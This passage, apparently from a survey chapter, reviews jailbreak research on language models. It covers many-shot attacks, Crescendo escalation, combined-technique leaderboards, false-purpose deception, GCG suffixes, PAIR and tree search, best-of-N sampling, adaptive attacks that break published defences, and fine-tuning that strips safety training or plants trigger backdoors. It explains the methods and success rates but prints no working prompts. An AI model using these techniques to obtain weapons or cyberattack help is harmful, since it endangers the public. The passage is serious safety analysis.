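The planted examples can be about a different subject from the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, examples drawn from all the other categories of harm worked as well as examples of deception, but examples drawn only from discrimination failed. Being able to use other subjects matters for serious misuse, because someone who wants to learn how to make a weapon has no correct answers about weapons to plant.

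The effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply, so a smaller value means a more successful attack. $C$ measures the model's initial resistance, and $\alpha$ measures how fast further examples reduce it. $K$ is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

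As an invented example, let $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. The harmful reply then has a typical probability of about 0.005% with one example, 1% with five and 37% with 100. If further training doubles $C$ to 20, the attacker needs 400 examples to reach 37%. The extra training helps a lot if the context window fits only 200 examples, but hardly at all if it fits thousands.

In Claude 2.0's ordinary safety training, supervised training and reinforcement learning both raised $C$ but did not lower $\alpha$. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, and again only $C$ changed. Learning harmless tasks from examples follows the same kind of power law, so a developer who suppressed this learning altogether might also remove an ability that users want. Larger models tended to learn faster from examples, so attacks on them needed fewer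 examples to succeed.

Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. Against an attack with 205 examples, placing warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) said that the company had put some mitigations in place but was still studying how much they reduced the model's usefulness.

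Later tests on small open-weight models partly confirm the power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced it on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested an improved version of the attack on the same model and got success rates above 60% with 64 examples, but found that more examples did not consistently help. The paper suggests that models of this size may use long prompts poorly. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of examples, and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. Some of what looked like learning from examples may therefore be refusals weakening more generally in very long prompts.

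### Escalation over several turns

Crescendo, an early attack of this type by Russinovich and colleagues, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives its original success rate as over 70%. A filter that checks one message at a time has difficulty detecting it.

Crescendo has become much less effective against some models. When Wang and colleagues had a language model carry it out, it succeeded on 31–43% of requests to GPT-4o and 35–44% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on at most 3% to GPT-5 and none to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fully scripted version would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues say that an earlier adaptation of Crescendo was much less effective because all its questions were written before the conversation began.

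Long conversations remain a risk. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attackers could respond to refusals over several turns, and their success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the 15 models. These attacks succeeded against Claude models 11–16% of the time, compared with a few per cent for single prompts. Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversations better than single prompts, so neither test can replace the other.

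### The FAR.AI leaderboard

People who write jailbreaks usually combine several techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested such combinations for FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. They collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, along with a few of their own. They reimplemented the ideas instead of copying the prompts, because developers block wording that circulates widely.

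Of the 67 blocks, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as the missing part of a fictitious technical book. Another 21, such as a persona, a claim of authority or planted examples, strengthen an attack. Seventeen are transformations, including encodings and turning text into images, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Each combination had one block to carry the request, any number of strengthening blocks, an optional follow-up and at most one transformation, since models often could not read a prompt that had gone through several. Even with these limits, more than 100 million combinations are possible.

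FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The test had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and half were technical questions that specialists had reviewed to check that they were dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose.

Running everything on everything would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three stages, separately for each model and domain:

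1. It had to work on at least half of eight requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 different requests.
3. Finally, it had to reach 75% on all 72, at which point FAR.AI counted it as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

Automated evaluators checked whether each reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. On 600 human-labelled replies, they counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. With that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and narrowly fail. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

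| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first column counts the requests that a model answered at least once in ten direct attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe by that measure, but nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none were on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's refusal of direct requests, the behaviour safety training most obviously targets, therefore predicted almost nothing about how well it would resist attack.

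When an expert red-teamer chose the combinations instead of drawing them at random, the share that worked universally rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The expert mostly chose blocks that also helped in the random tests, and much the same domains were weak in both searches (rank correlation 0.93). Many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains.

The two models that resisted these techniques may have done so largely because of the systems around them. Anthropic's service blocked every unmodified request to Fable 5 before the model generated anything, so the result for Fable 5 is evidence about the whole product, not safety training alone. OpenAI's service blocked few of the chemical requests in advance, so GPT-5.6 Sol itself or a later filter must have stopped the rest.

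Google's service blocked nearly all biological requests to Gemini in advance, but at most 2.8% in any other domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology but found some in all four other domains. Similarly, over 80% of biological requests to Grok were blocked, and no universal jailbreak was found for biology even with expert guidance. This suggests that the filters made the difference, although the blocking rates are for unmodified requests, and disguised ones might have passed more often. The evaluators also missed more of the successful attacks in biology than in any other domain.

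Newer versions did not improve evenly. Expert guidance led to ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none in any domain.

FAR.AI uses these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a developer meets if no known or easily discovered version of them can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not guarantee security, and that developers can reach it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. They recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. For now, an attacker refused by one company's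 model can try another's, but if Timm and colleagues are right, the weaker results reflect how much a developer has invested more than any limit of current techniques.

### What the cost estimates mean

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and twenty minor variants of one idea are not twenty separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a first one in a particular domain:

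$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\times\,\big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\big]\,\times\,\frac{N}{W}\,\times\,R$$

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs those that pass this first check on 103 in all, enough to be fairly confident that they are universal. $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt and $\bar{s}$ is the share of combinations that pass the first check, so the expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. $N$ is the number of combinations tested. $W$ is the sum of each combination's chance of passing both checks, so $N/W$ is roughly the number of combinations an attacker must test to find one that works. $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies.

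This gives $102 to $206 for Grok in the four domains where random search succeeded, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower figure, $24, for Grok's weakest domain. The amounts depend on the method and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

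If the search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. FAR.AI replaces $W$ with 3 in this case, because finding no working combination in 1,000 random draws rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about three in 1,000. If a fraction $q$ of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none would be about $e^{-1000q}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is 0.3%. The $14,200 is the average cost at that rate, and the real cost could be far higher.

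A rate of one in 1,000 would be compatible with the result and would mean 100,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The bound also applies only to someone who draws combinations at random. On Gemini, the expert's choices succeeded about 26 times as often as random ones. The expert found nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either, but 500 hand-picked attempts by one person are not enough to calculate a similar bound for other experts. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which it considers especially effective against the most robust models.

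### Lying about the purpose

Attackers can also exploit the help a model offers when it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion, which evaluates the model's output instead of sorting requests into safe and unsafe. The model may answer the harmless part of a question or offer a safer alternative. This should help with ambiguous requests, where a flat refusal would deny an honest user help.

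Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this against the model by claiming a false purpose. Their attacker, itself a language model, invents an innocent reason for its interest in a dangerous subject. It stays close to that subject from the start, whereas Crescendo begins with a neutral one. The attacker then picks up points from the model's replies and asks for more detail, always in keeping with the cover story. In one conversation it posed as a police officer writing a report on biological attacks. GPT-5 declined to explain how to use laboratory tools but offered an annotated list of equipment.

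The researchers use the term "para-jailbreaking" for cases where the model refuses the question but gives harmful information in the alternative it offers. They counted these cases separately from direct answers across 100 requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats.

| Model | Total success | Direct answer | Only in an alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 89% | 0% |
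| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 11% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 21% | 32% |

The attack did not need a strong model to write its questions. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo writing them, it still succeeded on 52% of the requests to GPT-5 and 31% of those to Claude. On a more general set of requests, adding harmless pictures raised its success rate against GPT-5 from 63% to 84%.

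How bad this is depends on the alternatives. The list in the police example included a freezer, a centrifuge and a steriliser, which are standard equipment in biology laboratories, and it is doubtful that they would help anyone much in making a weapon. The direct answers are firmer evidence. The attack looks much less effective on GPT-5 by this measure, with a rate of 11%, but Crescendo got no direct answers from either GPT-5 or Claude. Wang and colleagues also prove that deception makes harmful alternatives more likely. However, they assume most of that conclusion when they assume that deception is at least as likely as an ordinary attack to bring the model to a point where such alternatives are probable.

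As with the question about mixing cleaning products, the model in this experiment cannot always judge intent from text, because a real police officer and an impostor can type identical words. Judging the output instead avoids this problem only if the output is equally harmful whoever reads it, and the harm from a list of equipment depends on the reader. The developer can either train the model to treat every such conversation as an impostor's, which fails real officers, or verify users outside the conversation.

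Timm and colleagues point out that a question about getting a gun for a shooting becomes an ordinary question once the user leaves out the shooting. For the technical half of their test, they looked for requests that no such rewording could make innocent. The user's intent hardly matters for these requests, so a model can refuse them without working out who is asking. But even specialists find it hard to decide which requests qualify. The reviewers partly disagreed about the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous procedures overlap more with teaching and industry.

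## Bypass by automated search

FAR.AI's red-teamer picked working combinations far more often than chance, but experts are scarce. A program can do similar work by generating candidate prompts, scoring the target's reply to each, and building new candidates from the best ones. If it has the target's weights, it can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the probability of a reply. Through a public interface, it usually gets only the replies, so it has to search using those alone.

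### Gradient search for a suffix

A model whose reply has started as a harmful answer often continues that way. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for text that makes a model produce such an opening by itself. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string to minimise

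$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid \text{request}, s)$$

where $s$ is the added string, or suffix, and the compliant opening is a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. The attacker doesn't have to know what the rest of the answer should contain, and the same suffix can serve for many requests.

A token can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the program uses the gradient only to estimate how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would respond to swapping each token for another. It then tests several hundred of the promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process, 500 times in these experiments. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues minimised the loss over 25 requests together. A suffix found this way for Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

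The search needs the target's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish for their main models. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to closed models.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
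| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as answered if at least one of the four suffixes worked, and the PaLM 2 figures also allow eight replies to each prompt. The middle column is therefore closer to the success rate of a single attempt. The suffixes probably carried over well to the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

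This transfer did not last on every model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried suffixes optimised on Vicuna on later model versions and got harmful replies to 57% of requests from GPT-3.5, 4% from GPT-4 and none from Claude 2.1. Their requests and judge differed from those in the earlier tests, so the drop on GPT-4 is only a rough comparison. Most suffixes are also nonsense strings, which a filter can catch by checking how improbable the text is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended searching over ordinary text.

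### One model rewrites prompts for another

Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. In their method, called PAIR, the attacker model gets a harmful goal and some examples of persuasive strategies, and writes a prompt. The target replies and a judge model scores the reply. If the attempt failed, the attacker gets the refusal and the score, and writes a new prompt. The target sees each prompt in a fresh conversation, with no record of earlier attempts.

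With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR drew harmful replies from Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, from Gemini Pro on 73% and from GPT-4 on 48%. Its successes on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and succeeded on only 56%. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B and on none to Claude 2.1.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR from a single line of revisions to a branching search. At each step, the attacker model writes several versions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, the program sends the rest to the target, and the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next step.

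Tree search succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Removing branching cut the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning, the step that discards weak prompts, kept the success rate within 12 percentage points of 84% but nearly doubled the number of queries.

These methods still need a program to manage the search. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, removed most of that program. They gave the same written instructions to four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before replying). Each then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

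The study's overall success rate of 97.14% means only that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The results for individual targets are more informative, although each still combines four attackers. The highest score was reached on 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61% to GPT-4o, 34% to o4-mini and 3% to Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target reached the highest score on more than about 4% of them.

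Success also varied widely between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 got the highest score from at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often disclosed its tactics in its messages or started trying to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of stronger reasoning models could undermine the safety training of earlier models. Their results give this only limited support, because they did not compare attacking models that differed only in capability. The attacking models also mostly used strategies suggested in their instructions and showed little creativity beyond them. They mainly replaced the labour of applying human ideas, which still saves an attacker without expertise a lot of work.

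Researchers can also train models specifically to attack other models. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), in a passage on the threats of 2025 and 2026, describes investigator agents trained by reinforcement learning to draw out particular behaviours. Even investigators with one billion parameters jailbroke much larger models. This result and the 2026 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote deceptive questions that worked on GPT-5 suggest that restricting access to the strongest models would not stop automated attacks.

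### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker can also simply keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The trained model in the earlier worked example answered a dangerous request 0.46% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one answer is about 37% in 100 independent tries and about 99% in 1,000.

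In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) describe an automated attack that makes small random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters or scrambling characters, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful reply. It doesn't use the refusals to choose the next version. They tested it with 159 harmful requests and checked apparent successes by hand, counting incomplete answers if they contained relevant information.

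Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unmodified. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 variations per request and on 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% with 100 variations, at a cost of $9, and on 89% with 10,000.

The particular changes seem to matter less than the variety they add. Sending 500 variations of a prompt was 3.5 to 22 times as effective as sending the same text 500 times, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which changes worked, and when they resent a successful prompt, it got another harmful reply only 15–46% of the time. The attack mostly succeeds by chance, which is enough for someone who needs an answer only once.

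### Why the formula fails across requests

If every request had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would have become 99.5% after 1,000. The measured rates rose much more slowly, roughly following a power law:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of tries, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the two measured points has $b \approx 0.28$, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left side.

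| Tries per request | If all requests were equally hard | Power law through the measured points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 62% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 78% (measured) |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. They reanalysed the same data and found that each request on its own behaved as the formula for independent tries predicts, but that $p$ varied widely between requests. The easy requests succeed quickly, and after that the average depends on the hard ones. They prove that the average follows a power law when the number of requests with a given $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ for small $p$. With $b = 0.28$, there is a large concentration of requests that almost never succeed.

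For example, suppose one request in ten succeeds on 4.6% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate per try is still 0.46%, but 100 tries on a randomly chosen request now have a 9.9% chance of at least one success, compared with 37% if every request had the same success rate. The attacker can't treat the tries as independent, because each failure is evidence that the request is one of those that never succeed. After 100 failures, the chance that the request can succeed at all falls from 10% to 0.1%.

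Tries can also be dependent because they are too similar. A model that always picks its most probable next token gives nearly the same reply each time it receives the same prompt, and a fixed filter that blocks a prompt once will block it every time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the prompts or the system's behaviour vary randomly. It recommends counting how many different replies the tries produced. The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but a provider that sees thousands of variations of one dangerous request can suspend the account.

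Hughes and colleagues used the power law to forecast the attack's success rate after 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They suggest that the attack may eventually work on any request, but this is less certain, because a tenfold forecast is weak evidence about what happens after millions of tries. The curve for GPT-4o was already rising slightly faster than the power law predicted.

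*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the rate switches to faster, exponential growth after enough tries, but this paper finds the switch consistent with an effect of small test sets. Once only the hardest of a set of 159 requests is left, the average must follow the formula for a single request.

### A 2026 test of three Claude models

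The early rates for PAIR and tree search come from models that developers have long since replaced. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both methods on three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This red-team study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), which also supplied the earlier figures on persuasive messages, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child safety.

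Franco used four families of attack: tree search, PAIR, one-shot persuasion (a single reworded prompt with no feedback), and static techniques such as encodings and fixed role-play templates. Uncensored open-weight models wrote the tree-search, PAIR and persuasion prompts, so refusals by the attacker model did not block the attacks. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful.

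| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Static techniques | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The static techniques almost never succeeded in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the first two models. Tree search succeeded much more often, but more than half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at its first step. That step tries several prompts, so part of tree search's advantage over a single persuasive message probably comes from trying more prompts rather than from adapting to refusals.

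Success rates also varied widely between types of harm, which the averages don't show. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but on about 1% of those to each Fable model. On requests for psychological manipulation, tree search and persuasion together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three models overall but the worst on misinformation.

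Attempts that got no reply count as failures. Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of prompts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among prompts that got a reply, the success rates were as follows:

| Attack, answered prompts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

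Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from not replying, while the models really do differ in how well they resist persuasion. This distinction is useful for studying the models' training, but an attack that gets an empty reply has failed whatever the cause. If a safeguard classifier blocked those prompts, the lower rate in the first table measures real protection.

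A more serious problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, with a newer attacker model. The first round used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the second used a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. The model that scored prompts during the tree search also changed. A better attacker could therefore explain some of the apparent decline in resistance.

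Franco gives three reasons to doubt that a stronger attacker explains all of the difference in results. The two attacker models are similar in size and come from the same family. Tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not lower it. A stronger attacker should also help about equally with every method, but the gap is much larger for persuasion than for tree search.

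The last argument is weak because a better writer could easily help one-shot persuasion more than tree search. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, while tree search can make up for a poor first draft. Franco also states that the gap under tree search disappears among answered prompts, but the study's figures for those prompts are 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco treats the size of the difference as uncertain and defends only its direction. Nobody has retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

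The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Fable 5 was the most resistant model at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 ranked below Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. The judges saw only replies that the scoring model had flagged, so they could not recover successes it had missed. People checked only a small sample by hand, and about a fifth of the confirmed cases in it began like a refusal but then supplied the harmful content.

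Franco concludes that the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". "Reliably" seems too strong for a tree search that failed on more than nine requests in ten. But the search had at most three steps, and an attacker with many harmful requests to choose from could expect some to work.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or standard search methods not adapted to the defence. Only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, while the others target prompt injection.

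Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the automated search they thought most likely to succeed. One search used gradients, another trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite the best prompts from each round. They also held an online contest with over 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
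| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Over 95%, against as little as 1% for static attacks |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96%, against 2% for static attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
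| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions in two runs, one with a hidden task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

How well Circuit Breakers works depends heavily on the attack. Hughes and colleagues' random variations had succeeded on 52% of requests to a model with this defence, and the trained attacker succeeded on all of them. Against MELON, the attacker model benefited from knowing the design. Once it had a description of the defence, it wrote instructions that took effect in the real run but not in the comparison run.

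On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since the whole group gets credit if one member succeeds, but it does show that a defence can stop an automated search and still fail against a person.

These experiments tested whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. In the tests of detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user would not see. Most of the detectors were small models, so the results may not carry over to the safeguards around the strongest products. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

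Their main argument is that a successful attack proves a defence is breakable, whereas a failed one shows only that this attack was not enough. Franco's attacks were fairly weak by that standard. They responded to refusals, but nobody had redesigned them around Anthropic's safeguards or let them run for long. The 5.0% for tree search on Fable 5 is therefore probably below what a determined attacker could achieve, though the study can't show by how much.

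## Removing safety training by changing the model's weights

The attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone who has the weights can change them by training the model further. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do something similar without seeing the weights. They upload example conversations, the provider trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customers use that copy through the provider's interface.

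Ordinary fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the request in the $i$-th example and $a_i$ is the reply the model should learn. Developers use the same objective for supervised fine-tuning. Nothing in it protects refusals, so they survive only if the new examples happen not to disturb them.

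In the earlier example, safety training divided the odds of a harmful answer by $e^4$, which reduced its probability from 20% to 0.46%. Retraining that multiplies the odds by $e^4$ returns the probability to 20%, and retraining that multiplies them by $e^8$ raises it to 93%. The change stays in the weights, so the attacker can then ask in plain words.

### Ten harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much retraining it takes to remove safety training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. They also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the highest score on a five-point harmfulness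 scale.

| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 31.8%, from 5.5% | 16.1%, from 0.3% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 23.9%, from 4.5% | 12.1%, from 0.6% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 took five updates to its weights. The models also complied with kinds of requests that were not in the examples. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

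A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data, for example to make a homework helper, may weaken its refusals without meaning to and may not think to test them again. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training only on helpful answers may push it towards helping with everything. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

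Adding refusals to the training data reduced the damage. With 100 refusals added to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With 1,000 added to Alpaca, it was 22.1% instead of 31.8%. Both rates were still higher than before fine-tuning. A provider could add such data to every customer's fine-tuning job, but nobody can make someone who has downloaded the weights do so.

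### What fine-tuning services screen for

According to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), providers currently defend against adversarial fine-tuning by filtering the uploaded data, testing the tuned model and moderating its use.

Data filters can miss an attack because the training data need not look harmful. OpenAI's screening in 2023 flagged none of the 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, but GPT-4 labelled all 100 as harmful when asked to judge them, so a better filter would have stopped that attack. The researchers also wrote ten examples that had no harmful content but were designed to make the model put obedience first. These passed every filter the researchers tried, including GPT-4, and fine-tuning on them raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies that were harmful from 0% to 87.3%.

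Testing the tuned model can also miss harmful behavior, because an attacker can train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. One such version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, screened customers' training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked models on all three services in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They scored replies from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples. Their strongest method, which trains a model to comply with requests that use one particular jailbreak, produced scores close to 1 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,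 including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A training job cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models the team tested for general knowledge scored about the same as before. Prompt jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, so a retrained model may be more useful to an attacker than one jailbroken with a prompt.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards. This seems about right for open weights, but it is less convincing for a hosted service, where the provider can monitor how a customer uses the tuned model and withdraw it. However, any moderation of live use evidently did not stop these tests. The models tested are now old, and the services may have changed their checks since.

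For a more thorough check, Egler and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 audit fine-tuned models. It could read the training data, question each model before and after training, and design its own tests. They gave it eight attacks that had got past OpenAI's existing defences and five harmless fine-tuned models. At a threshold where 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks. Running a standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4%.

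The false-alarm rate was measured in 100 audits of only five harmless models, so it could be quite different across a provider's real customers. Even if the true rate is 1%, most flagged jobs would be harmless if malicious jobs are as rare as malicious requests. The auditor is therefore reasonable for choosing jobs for a person to review, but a poor basis for rejecting customers automatically.

### Open weights and altered copies

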